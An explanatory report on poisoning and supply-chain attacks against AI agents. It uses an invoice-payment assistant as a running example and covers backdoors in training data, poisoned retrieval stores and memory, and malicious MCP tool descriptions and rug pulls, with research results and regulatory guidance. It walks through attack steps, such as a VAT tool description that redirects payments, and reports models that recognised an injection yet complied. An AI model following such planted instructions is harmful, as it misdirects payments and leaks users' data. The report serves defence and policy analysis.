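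A standard that limited poisoned text to 0.1 per cent of training data, the share an earlier experiment assumed an attacker could control, would allow 260 million poisoned tokens for the largest model in the study. That is roughly 155,000 documents of this length, over 600 times as many as the attack needed. A stricter percentage would help only until a model was trained on a larger dataset. The limit would have to be a number of documents, but developers can count only the poisoned documents they recognise.

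Spot checks are also unlikely to find the 250 poisoned documents. If the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents and an inspector reads 4,000 at random, the chance of seeing even one of the 250 is about 0.4 per cent.

An attacker may be able to poison far more training data than an attack needs. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would affect about 0.27 per cent of a widely used training collection. That estimate is an upper limit on what someone could get past the editors, but it is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

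### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic calls the backdoors "simple" and the behaviour they trigger "low-stakes". A model that produced gibberish would leave the accounts department without an answer. To steal money, a backdoored model would have to recognise a payment task and produce a well-formed call containing the attacker's account number. The study does not show whether that would take 250 documents or many more, and the researchers list backdoors in agents among the questions for future work.

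Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a language model. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, though their developers rarely publish the sizes, and the finding may or may not hold at that scale.

The biggest gap is that the team did not test whether its backdoors survive post-training, which makes a commercial model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. But an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that gibberish backdoors survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, although they had planted theirs after pre-training.

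The study undermines the idea that a huge training set dilutes poisoned data until it is harmless, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make the invoice assistant redirect payments.

Some later work tries to find backdoors in finished models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that can find the trigger because poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files, so a company that only rents access to a model has to ask the developer to run the scanner.

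### Instruction sets and other fine-tuning data

A company that buys an assistant is more likely to let in poisoned data through fine-tuning, because it may collect that data itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on sets that contained between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a compliant answer. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so it would have passed an ordinary acceptance test.

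The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to the weights. A small number of poisoned examples can also be enough. The study describes work by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned instruction examples made an older model treat a chosen phrase as negative. A hundred examples would be 2 per cent of a company's set of 5,000 old invoice queries.

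Contractors who write such examples are one possible source, as Souly and colleagues point out, though they add that nobody has studied this route much. Suppliers are another, if the company builds the set from its logs. A supplier writes only the e-mails, not the correct answers, but that can be enough if the company takes the assistant's past answers as correct without checking them. An injection that worked once would then go into the training set as an example of good work.

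A company can repair a poisoned model fairly easily if it or its vendor has kept the original model and a record of where every training example came from. It removes the bad examples and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest. Training the poisoned model further on clean examples is riskier, since it may hide the backdoor without removing it.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

An attacker can poison a retrieval store without changing the model's weights. The retrieval software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts an employee's question the same way, then copies the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's into the context window. For the attack to work, the attacker's passage must be among the closest and must lead the model to the answer the attacker wants.

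Zou, Geng and colleagues presented *PoisonedRAG* at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Each of their poisoned passages has one part to get it retrieved and another to make the model give a false answer. In the version that assumes the least access, the attacker cannot inspect or query the search software. The attacker opens the passage with the expected question, then adds a short text, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. With five such passages for each question, in stores of millions of texts, the system gave the false answer about 90 per cent of the time.

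Five poisoned passages in a store of 2.5 million make up 0.0002 per cent of it. That percentage is unhelpful because the search picks the passages that most resemble the question, so the model never sees the millions of others. Percentages are just as unhelpful for training text, but for a different reason.

The experiment favored the attacker, who knew the questions in advance. The questions had short factual answers, and the language models were older. But some questions in an accounts department are also easy to guess and have short answers, such as which bank account Hartmann uses.

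The attacker needs a way to get text into the store. If the store is a public wiki, he can add the text himself. If it belongs to the company, he could send in a sheet headed "Hartmann: payment details" and hope that an employee files it. The sheet needs only a false account number and no instructions to the agent, so an injection filter would find nothing in it.

Deleting the sheet may not be enough, because the search software keeps its own copies of the passages, and an agent may have quoted them in summaries that are now also in the store. If every passage carries the identifier of its source document, an administrator can remove all direct copies in minutes and then search the logs for answers that used them. Without identifiers, it is safer to rebuild the whole store.

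### Poisoned memory

An agent that keeps notes can poison its own future work. In the example from the first section, the invoice assistant read an e-mail and saved the note "Hartmann changed banks in March" to its memory. When an employee asks for a payment in June, the e-mail may no longer be in the context window, and the model receives the note as an established fact. The note omits the e-mail's sender, which is the detail that might have made somebody suspicious.

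Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed how little access an attacker needs when several users share one memory. Their target agents stored finished queries along with the reasoning behind the answers, and looked up similar ones as examples for new queries. The attack on an agent for medical records works roughly like this:

1. The attacker, an ordinary user, asks about patient A and adds a remark that leads the agent to look up patient B instead.
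2. The agent writes this detour into its own reasoning and stores it with the query.
3. The attacker repeats the query with shorter and shorter remarks, until the stored record looks like a normal question that the agent happened to answer by way of patient B.
4. A doctor later asks about patient A. The agent finds the stored records, imitates them and returns the wrong patient's data.

The agents stored the malicious records in more than 95 per cent of attempts, and the later attack succeeded in about 70 per cent. The attacker could not edit the memory directly.

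Those rates probably overstate the danger to a system that has been in use for a while. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on medical-records agents and found it far less effective when the memory already contained legitimate records, which the agent could retrieve instead of the planted ones. A new assistant with an almost empty memory would be the easiest target. An established assistant might also be vulnerable on rare topics, because its memory would contain few genuine notes about them.

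People who don't use an agent can still alter its memory through what it reads. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described companies doing this for advertising, in *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit*. Some websites had "Summarise with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a ready-made prompt, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Whether the instruction stayed in memory depended on the assistant, but a fraudster could use the same kind of button to make an assistant recommend a bank account.

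Anyone who can see the memory can delete a poisoned note, but finding what it led to takes longer. After the June payment, the assistant may have written a second note, "paid Hartmann's new account, as usual", which still supports the first note's claim after somebody has deleted the first note. If the staff filed a summary of the payment, the false account is also in the retrieval store. Next year's instruction set may contain the whole exchange.

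### Where data came from, and whether it is clean

Much official advice on poisoned data is about *provenance*, the record of where data came from and who changed it. NSA and its partners want a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. They recommend a cryptographic hash for each dataset and a digital signature from everyone who revises the data.

A correct address, date and hash do not show that the data is clean. In split-view poisoning of a web dataset, the attacker replaces a page after the list's author has seen a harmless version, and a hash taken when the author saw it exposes the change. In frontrunning, the malicious edit is already in Wikipedia's official snapshot, so the address and date are correct and the hash matches because it was computed from the poisoned text.

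The agencies are aware of this. They recommend content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin and edits, but cite a warning that these alone do not let anyone determine whether the content is "true". They also suggest that buyers demand a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data, though a supplier could sign one in good faith without ever having checked for compromised data.

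Showing that a dataset is clean requires examining the data or testing the model, and both methods can miss poisoning. Automatic checks can find passages that differ statistically from the rest. They would probably catch several hundred random tokens but might miss a well-written page about Hartmann's bank account. Testing the model reveals a backdoor only if the tester happens to use the trigger. The NSA considers it impractical for now to prescribe exact filtering methods for web-scale data and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

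Provenance is still worth recording, mostly because it lets developers trace poisoned data later. If somebody reports that a website served poisoned pages in March, a developer with good records can establish which models trained on those pages rather than guess.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the agencies' guidance and "encouraged" agencies and critical infrastructure operators to review it, so the guidance is not binding. Most of the advice is sound, but the 250-document study, published five months later, weakens the case for two parts of it.

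If there are few poisoned examples, the guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model forgets them. In the study, mixing in far more clean data barely helped. Training on clean data *after* the poisoned data did weaken one backdoor, so the advice may hold for clean data added later. But to follow it, a developer would have to know when the poisoned data arrived or train for longer than otherwise needed.

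The guidance also treats gradual changes in performance as a sign of data drift, the normal change in a system's inputs over time, and abrupt changes as a sign of an attack. A well-made backdoor doesn't change performance until someone uses its trigger, so an operator who watches only for sudden drops would miss it.

For web-crawled text, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. This would force an attacker to control many sites, but it would also discard most of what people write, since an ordinary article appears on only one. The agencies also advise organisations not to use such data if they cannot check it properly. The company with the invoice assistant can hardly comply, because the general-purpose model inside the assistant was almost certainly trained on web text. It can, however, ask the model's developer for test results on the developer's filtering,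 which the guidance also recommends.

### Principle 7 of the ETSI baseline

The provisions of Principle 7 of EN 304 223, "Secure the supply chain", do not mention bought or collected datasets, although a provision on protecting sensitive data refers to that principle "for details on securing data". Principle 7 requires developers and operators to follow secure software supply-chain processes, and operators must justify in writing any use of poorly documented or poorly secured "models, or components". ETSI does mention datasets under other principles. The heading of Principle 7 also lists data custodians among those responsible, but none of its provisions assigns them a duty.

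An auditor could reasonably treat a dataset as a component. An undocumented instruction set would then need a written justification and a risk assessment. A vendor could argue just as easily that a component is a piece of software. The omission of datasets is odd, because ETSI's 2021 report *Data Supply Chain Security* had sections on the sources, curation and exchange of data.

Principle 7 requires developers and operators to re-evaluate released models before using them. This helps catch a model that performs badly, but a backdoored model would pass. For public training data, the standard relies on the documentation duties in Principle 8. The stated reason is that poisoned data will probably be discovered after training, "if at all".

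### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must have data management practices that cover, among other things, the data's origin and how they collect, label and clean it. They must examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

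Article 10 mainly addresses poor or unfair data and doesn't mention attackers. A poisoned example is arguably an error, so a provider that never checked for any would have trouble defending itself. Still, a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents can pass every statistical test of quality in Article 10. Article 15 contains the explicit duty to deal with data poisoning, which applies "where appropriate".

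Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have a different duty, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary shows in broad outline where the content came from but provides no evidence that it is clean.

### China's standards on training and annotation data

China has the most detailed rules of the four. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a recommended standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45652. It applies to services that generate content for the public, so it does not cover an assistant for a company's own accounts department.

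Its strict provenance rules require a provider to record the web address of material from websites, the contract or licence for data from other organisations, and the authorisation of users whose data it collects. The provider must also label each batch of training data so that the contents remain traceable, which would make it much easier to find the models trained on data from a poisoned source.

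The best-known number in the standard is a 5 per cent limit on illegal or harmful information from any one source. The limit covers 29 categories of content risk defined in a companion standard and does not measure poisoning. In the final checks, people read at least 4,000 items drawn at random, and at least 96 per cent must be free of risky content, so a sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 bad items and still pass. Automatic tools then examine at least 10 per cent of all the data, of which at least 98 per cent must be free of risky content. These thresholds make sense for offensive text, whose effect plausibly grows with its amount, but they would let through an attack that used a few hundred documents, even if the assessor recognised every poisoned item in the sample.

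SAMR treats poisoning separately and describes it well. One form uses many wrong labels or irrelevant items to degrade a model in general. Another, which is close to a backdoor, uses items with a specific feature to cause errors on specific inputs. But SAMR only recommends checking for poisoned data, and the evaluation procedure lists the result as optional, so a provider can pass the assessment without checking for it.

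SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), in force since the same day, covers the tools, rules and people involved in labelling data, including how annotators are trained and assigned tasks. Few other standards cover annotators, who can write directly into a fine-tuning set.

The practical effect of the recommended standards is uncertain. The companion standard, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), supports the registration of public AI services, which gives providers a strong reason to follow it. But the translators doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

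### Is a memory note training data or input?

These documents mostly divide data into what a model learns from and what it works on. In the ETSI baseline, training determines or improves a model's parameters, and input data is what the system calculates an output from. The AI Act similarly defines training data as data used to fit the system's "learnable parameters", and input data as data the system receives or acquires and bases an output on.

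A memory note changes no parameters, so it is not training data under either definition. It is input when the assistant reads it. But most rules on input are written for material that comes from outside and matters for one output, whereas this note came from the assistant and affects every later payment to Hartmann. Its effect is closer to that of a training example, yet none of the standards' protections for training examples apply to it.

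Some of ETSI's general provisions do apply to an assistant's memory. ETSI defines a data custodian as whoever controls the integrity of data that a system needs to function, which includes notes and retrieval stores. A company could name a custodian for the assistant's memory and add the memory to its asset inventory. The recommendation that operators be able to restore a known good state also applies, as long as their backups include the memory. A company that did none of this could still plausibly claim conformity, because the standard never mentions memory.

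One paragraph of the AI Act comes close to covering poisoned agent memory. Article 15 requires high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing the input for future operations. An agent that reads its own notes creates this kind of feedback loop. Whether it "learns" is debatable, because its weights stay fixed but its behaviour changes with what it has stored. A user would say that it had learned Hartmann's new account. However, the paragraph is about bias, and a false account number does not easily count as bias.

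The NSA guidance refers in its title to data used to "train and operate" AI systems, and the agencies say user feedback that goes into a model should be protected like training data. That principle would also suit agent memory, but the guidance applies it only to the model, and its detailed advice concerns datasets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) mentions knowledge bases alongside datasets in its advice on AI supply chains, chiefly as material that organisations keep for retraining. China's standard defines only pre-training and fine-tuning data, so it covers a stored note only once someone trains a model on that note.

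Adding "memory" to the definition of training data would be a poor fix, because developers can filter a dataset once before a training run, while an agent may write notes all day. A rule for memory would have to apply each time the agent writes a note. It could require that every note carry its source and date, that notes based on outside text expire unless a person confirms them, and that the operator be able to list all actions that relied on a given note. For the invoice assistant, ordinary code can also enforce a simpler rule that bank details must come from the supplier records, never from memory.

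## Tools, connectors and the software an agent loads

The invoice assistant's tools also bring outside text into the context window, because each comes with a description written by its maker. The model can't inspect the tool itself, so it relies on this description for what the tool does.

Suppose the company wants the assistant to check suppliers' VAT numbers, and an administrator connects a free tool from the internet. Its entry might look like this:

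```
name:         check_vat_number
description:  Checks whether a European VAT number is valid.
parameters:   country, number
```

The model uses a tool's description to decide when to call it and the parameters to decide what to send, so a developer can add a tool without retraining the model. But the tool's maker can write anything in the description, including text unrelated to what the tool does.

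### A dishonest description

Suppose the maker adds that suppliers with a recently changed VAT number must be paid through a clearing account, and gives an account number. The attack then works like this:

1. The scaffolding fetches the list of tools and copies every description into the context window, so the VAT tool's text sits beside that of the company's own payment tool.
2. An employee asks the assistant to pay the Hartmann invoice.
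3. The model takes the sentence about the clearing account for company procedure and returns a payment call with that account number.
4. The company's payment tool, which has no fault, carries out the call.

The VAT tool never ran, so the log contains no call to it. A filter on incoming mail would have found nothing either. This attack is *tool poisoning*, a form of prompt injection that affects every task while the tool stays connected.

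The maker can also publish an honest description, wait for the administrator to approve the tool, and change the text later, which researchers call a "rug pull". NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious tool server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp connector. The server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description made the agent hand over the user's WhatsApp messages, even though the trusted connector worked normally.

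A poisoned tool description is a different problem from a flaw in the tool's code. The same guidance mentions one such flaw, CVE-2025-49596, in a program for testing tool servers. The program accepted unverified input, which let attackers run their own commands on the machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. A scan of a tool's code can miss a poisoned description because the tool may work correctly and the scaffolding copies the text as its developers intended.

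### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools, and an MCP *client* is the part of the agent's software that connects to it. The MCP project reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Claude's connector directory lists over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

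In the current version, dated 28 July 2026, client and server exchange four kinds of message that matter here:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns each tool's name, description and input format.
3. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a call with the tool's name and the model's values, such as a country and a VAT number.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

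The server's operator controls the tool descriptions, the parameter explanations and the results, all of which reach the model. The operator may also change the list of tools at any time, and the server should then notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says servers *must* validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user what they are about to send, check results before passing them to the model, and keep a log. A person *should* always be able to refuse a call. Most of the requirements therefore fall on servers, and an attacker who runs a server will ignore them.

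The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat a tool's *annotations* as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Annotations are optional hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it can safely be called again or whether it reaches outside systems. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that clients can use these hints to decide whether to ask for confirmation, so a dishonest server could give a false hint to avoid that request. The specification does not require clients to check the wording of a tool's description.

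The overview of the protocol's previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) says that applications must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. Consent would help in the VAT example only if the employee saw and checked the account number. It helps less with a rug pull. The NSA found that an approved server can often change its capabilities without new approval. The NSA also quotes the protocol's documentation, which acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

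### Poisoned descriptions in twelve frameworks

Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a ready-made software package that connects the model to its tools and could in principle check the tools' descriptions before they reach the model. It was unclear whether any framework did this until November 2026, when Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) published the first comparison across frameworks, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. Both work at Dynatrace, a software company.

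The researchers tested eleven popular frameworks and, for comparison, OpenAI's programming interface without a framework, which they count as the twelfth. They combined each with 18 models and 45 attacks, for 9,720 trials in total. In every trial, the agent had two tool servers. An honest one could read and write files and send web requests, while a malicious one supplied poisoned text, in most attacks through a tool's description. The researchers planted a secret in a folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and recorded whether it tried to read the secret or send something to an address they controlled.

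Earlier tests had mostly counted an attack as successful if the model *produced* the call the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools run and kept a separate log at the receiving address. Leaving out errors and skipped combinations, 2,113 of 9,215 trials succeeded, or 22.9 per cent. The evidence for these successes varies in strength:

- In 255 trials, the secret arrived at the researchers' address.
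- In 487, the agent contacted the address but did not deliver the secret.
- In 1,371, the agent sent off a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the address.

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 2.8 per cent of trials. That is probably too low an estimate of the danger, because 1,067 of the calls in the last group went to tools on the malicious server, which only pretended to send the data on. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained. The overall rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points in a second full run.

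| Framework | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% |
| Haystack | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | 23.4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 23.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 24.1% |
| LangChain | 24.2% |
| DSPy | 25.2% |
| OpenAI interface, no framework | 25.3% |
| Agno | 25.6% |
| CrewAI | 26.1% |
| smolagents | 34.4% |

Eight of the frameworks did about as well as having no framework at all. Two did clearly better, though neither was designed to stop tool poisoning. Pydantic AI does not let two tools register under the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that reused the name of a legitimate tool. Without those trials, its rate would be 25 per cent, like the rest. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call that a poisoned description asked for, even though the model had produced it, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened product. At the other end of the range, smolagents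 presents tools to the model as program code and does little to validate calls, which the researchers think makes attacks easier.

The test setup may have raised some of these rates. For five frameworks, including LangChain and smolagents, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious tool when two names matched. They did this because those frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools.

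They also read the frameworks' code and found where each one passes descriptions to the model. No framework checked the descriptions for suspicious instructions, limited their length or compared them with earlier versions. Agno's confirmation feature and smolagents' isolated environments limit what a call can do, but they don't check the text that led to it.

### The model made most of the difference

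Success rates varied far more between models than between frameworks.

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 0.4%, Opus 4.8 1.5%, Sonnet 5 1.9%, Haiku 4.5 12.5%, Sonnet 4.5 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1 3.6%, V3.2 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 12.4%, GPT-OSS-120B 38.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 21.6%, Ministral 3 14B 34.3%, Mistral Large 3 43.7% |
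| Zhipu | GLM-5 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout 28.1%, Llama 4 Maverick 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro 49.7% |

Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. A model can also recognise an attack and still comply with it. In four of the ten trials where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it described the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

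Some of the low rates may reflect poor tool use rather than resistance, since a model that handles tools badly will also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. The study did not measure whether each model could finish its task without an attack. The attacks were also adapted from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. An attacker who tailored a description to one model might do considerably better, as adaptive attackers did against prompt-injection filters.

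Instructions in Chinese or German that presented data theft as a compliance requirement worked 66 per cent of the time, while instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked. The study measured only data theft, with one request per trial, so it does not show how often a poisoned description would redirect a payment.

Shaikh and Montaruli also built the kind of scanner that the frameworks lack. It looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length when the agent first loads a tool. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only told the model to use a related tool instead, which is normal in a description. Most of the attacks that got through were worded as policy, written in another language or placed outside the description, so a company could not rely on the scanner alone.

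### Why the vendors rejected the reports

The researchers sent five reports to four organisations before publication, and all five were rejected.

- **LangChain** replied to one report that its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them, and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The other report said that LangChain skips a check on the format of tool inputs, and LangChain answered that this was intended.
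- **Microsoft**, responding about its framework AutoGen, said that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, which the study tested.
- **deepset**, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service. It promised to explain the implications more clearly in its documentation.
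- **The MCP development kit's maintainers** said that the protection against rug pulls is for the application to review tool calls, since an attacker controls any notification that the server sends.

Microsoft's argument is strong when the server runs on the user's own computer, as both servers did in the study. A malicious program there may be able to read the secret file and send it out without going through a model, so poisoning a description would gain its author little. But a remote server has no such access. The operator of the VAT tool can reach the company's payment service only through the text that the assistant reads, so the description gives him access he would otherwise lack.

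LangChain is right that a general-purpose library can't tell whether "use the clearing account" is fraud or a customer's real procedure, and that users would complain if it silently altered their tools' instructions. The scanner's false alarms suggest how often legitimate instructions could be wrongly flagged. This is a good reason not to block descriptions by default, but a library could still show developers when a description has changed.

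The maintainers are right that a notification from the attacker is worthless as a safeguard, but a client can detect a changed description without one. It can hash each description when somebody approves the tool, then fetch the list again later and compare the hashes. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this but left testing it for future work.

The paper calls the overall result an "accountability vacuum" and says that the MCP specification has no mandatory requirements for handling descriptions. That is still broadly true, but the paper cites the protocol's 2024 version as current and so omits the later rule on annotations.

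### A connector that copied the mail

Vetting a server once, as deepset suggests, would not have prevented the best-known attack through a connector. Companies use Postmark to send automatic e-mails such as invoices and password resets. An unknown developer copied the code of Postmark's official MCP connector and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public library of software packages. The first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing e-mail to the developer's address.

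The security firm Koi Security discovered the change that month. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but nobody knows how many companies used the altered version or how many e-mails it copied. The developer removed the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies that companies had already installed.

The tool sent e-mail, as described, and the model did what the user wanted. The code that stole the data was inside the tool, so neither a scanner that checks descriptions nor a model fully resistant to malicious instructions would have caught it. A company that stayed on version 1.0.15 until somebody had reviewed the next one would have been safe. But waiting for a review conflicts with the usual advice to install updates promptly, and a company with dozens of connectors may not have anyone to do the reviews.

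Skills combine both risks, since they can contain scripts as well as instructions. In February 2026 Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it had examined on ClawHub, a public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Most included instructions for the user to first install another program, which stole passwords. A reviewer who checked only the scripts in the package could have missed the attack, because the instructions pointed to harmful software outside the package.

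### What the guidance recommends

OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, lists tool poisoning third and software supply chain attacks fourth. Its definition of tool poisoning includes a tool's output as well as the tool itself. The short entries on these two risks contain no advice on what a company should do about them. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to the tool poisoning entry, gives the example of a document summariser whose description includes an instruction to send e-mail addresses to an outside site first. Microsoft therefore warns its cloud customers about an attack that it did not accept as a flaw in AutoGen, which is consistent if the customer is responsible for checking.

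FlowHunt's *MCP Tool Poisoning and Rug Pulls* reports that another OWASP guide recommends a signed manifest for every tool, listing its description, input format, version and permissions. The manifest is signed after a security review. As with a signed system prompt, this would stop a rug pull as long as the agent's software refuses anything without a valid signature.

The NSA's guidance on MCP is more detailed, but it is voluntary. It recommends that organisations:

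- choose connectors that somebody still maintains, and give their code the strictest available review
- run servers locally where private data is involved
- be cautious about letting agents discover new tools by themselves, unless something verifies where the tools come from
- isolate each tool and send outgoing traffic through a filter
- sign messages and treat every tool's output as untrusted
- keep an inventory of servers with their versions, and search the network for unauthorised ones.

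An outgoing filter might have stopped the agents in the study from contacting the researchers' address. It would not stop the payment in the VAT example, which goes through the company's own bank. Signed messages would not stop that payment either, because a dishonest maker can sign a false description. The NSA describes poisoned descriptions and unreviewed changes to approved servers, but it does not recommend that organisations read the descriptions or compare them with the approved versions.

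NIST's 2024 guidance on developing AI models securely, SP 800-218A, recommends verifying the integrity, origin and security of acquired AI components and scanning them for malicious content before use. Its examples are datasets, reward models (which score a model's answers during training), adaptation layers and configuration parameters. A connector is ordinary software, so NIST's general advice on third-party code applies to it. A tool description doesn't fit well as either an AI component or ordinary software, although a cautious buyer could treat it as configuration.

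The guidance from the five countries' security agencies also covers connectors. The scope of the Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), includes risks that enter through "system components, integrations and downstream use". The agencies want companies to check suppliers before deployment, but a company could do this by examining the VAT tool's code and its maker's certificates without reading the three lines that the model receives.

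### Who should check a description

| Party | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Server author | Write an honest description and announce changes | May be the attacker |
| Model developer | Train the model to resist suspicious instructions | Does not know which procedures the company really has |
| Framework developer | Record approved descriptions and stop the agent when one changes | Cannot judge whether an instruction is legitimate |
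| Deployer, meaning whoever connects the server | Choose the server, read the description and restrict payments | May not notice later changes unless the software reports them |

The model developer currently provides most of the protection, because training is the only deliberate defence the study found at work. This protection is fragile. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, and a model update could weaken it without anybody at the company noticing.

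The deployer should be responsible for approving a tool's description, since only the deployer knows what the tool is for and can decline to connect it. An administrator in the accounts department could see that a VAT checker's description shouldn't mention a clearing account. Reading a description once takes a minute, but rereading every description each morning is unrealistic, so framework developers should be responsible for detecting changes. Their software already handles every description and can detect a change by comparing two hashes, without interpreting the text.

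The July revision of MCP makes agreement on this more urgent. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the revision moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, and that companies have twelve months to prepare.

Either the vendor or the customer could be the deployer of the invoice assistant. The vendor chose the framework and the original tools, so it should be responsible for those. The customer's administrator added the VAT tool, and the vendor may not know about it. The customer should therefore ask for a setting that blocks new or changed tools until a named person approves them, and for a contract that states which company that person works for.

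## Agent identity, delegated permissions and chains of agents

After a named person has approved every tool, the payment service still has to determine whose calls to accept. This requires authentication and *authorisation*, which establishes what an authenticated caller may do. Companies have long done both for employees and ordinary programs, but an AI agent fits neither group well. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains that traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once.

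### Who made the payment?

The quickest way to get the invoice assistant working is to give it an employee's password. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* reports that this has become common. In a similar arrangement, the agent runs on the employee's computer with all the rights of her account. A company can also set up a service account, a login that belongs to a program, and let the whole department use the assistant through it.

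Suppose Weber works in accounts, and €4,312 has gone to a bank account nobody recognises. How the AI assistant logged in determines what an investigator can learn from the payment service's log.

| How the assistant logs in | Log entry | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| With Weber's password | Weber paid €4,312 | Whether Weber or the assistant did it |
| Through a shared service account | The assistant paid €4,312 | Who asked for it, and whether that person was allowed to |
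| With its own identity and a permission from Weber | The assistant paid €4,312 for Weber under permission 7741 | Why the model chose that account |

With a shared password, Weber could be blamed for a payment she never requested, or could blame the assistant for one she made herself. Security engineers call the missing property *non-repudiation*, meaning that whoever carried out an action cannot credibly deny it later. NIST singles out financial transactions as a case where it matters. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds that a log under an employee's name cannot show whether the agent took an unexpected route to finish a task she did assign.

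A shared service account makes it unclear on what authority a payment was made. If an intern who is only allowed to view invoices asks the assistant to pay one, the payment service checks the assistant's rights, not the intern's. The intern has then exceeded his authority without any technical skill, and possibly without noticing.

Many agents use a static API key, a fixed string that gives anyone who has it access to a service without proving who they are. According to NIST, these keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files, logs and markdown files. Agents' instruction files are commonly written in markdown too, and a key left in one is as exposed as a password in a system prompt.

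The Coalition for Secure AI proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking these before every critical operation. This would detect an assistant whose software somebody had replaced, but not one following instructions in a thief's e-mail, because that assistant still runs the approved code and model.

### The confused deputy, with broad and narrow permissions

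The term "confused deputy" comes from the programmer Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a case from a commercial computer service. A compiler there had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics in it. A customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file in that folder that held the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

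In the invoice example, the thief takes the customer's place. Suppose the assistant's service account can pay anyone up to €5,000 without approval.

1. Weber asks the assistant to pay the Hartmann invoice of €4,312.
2. The model reads the thief's e-mail and returns a payment call with the thief's account number.
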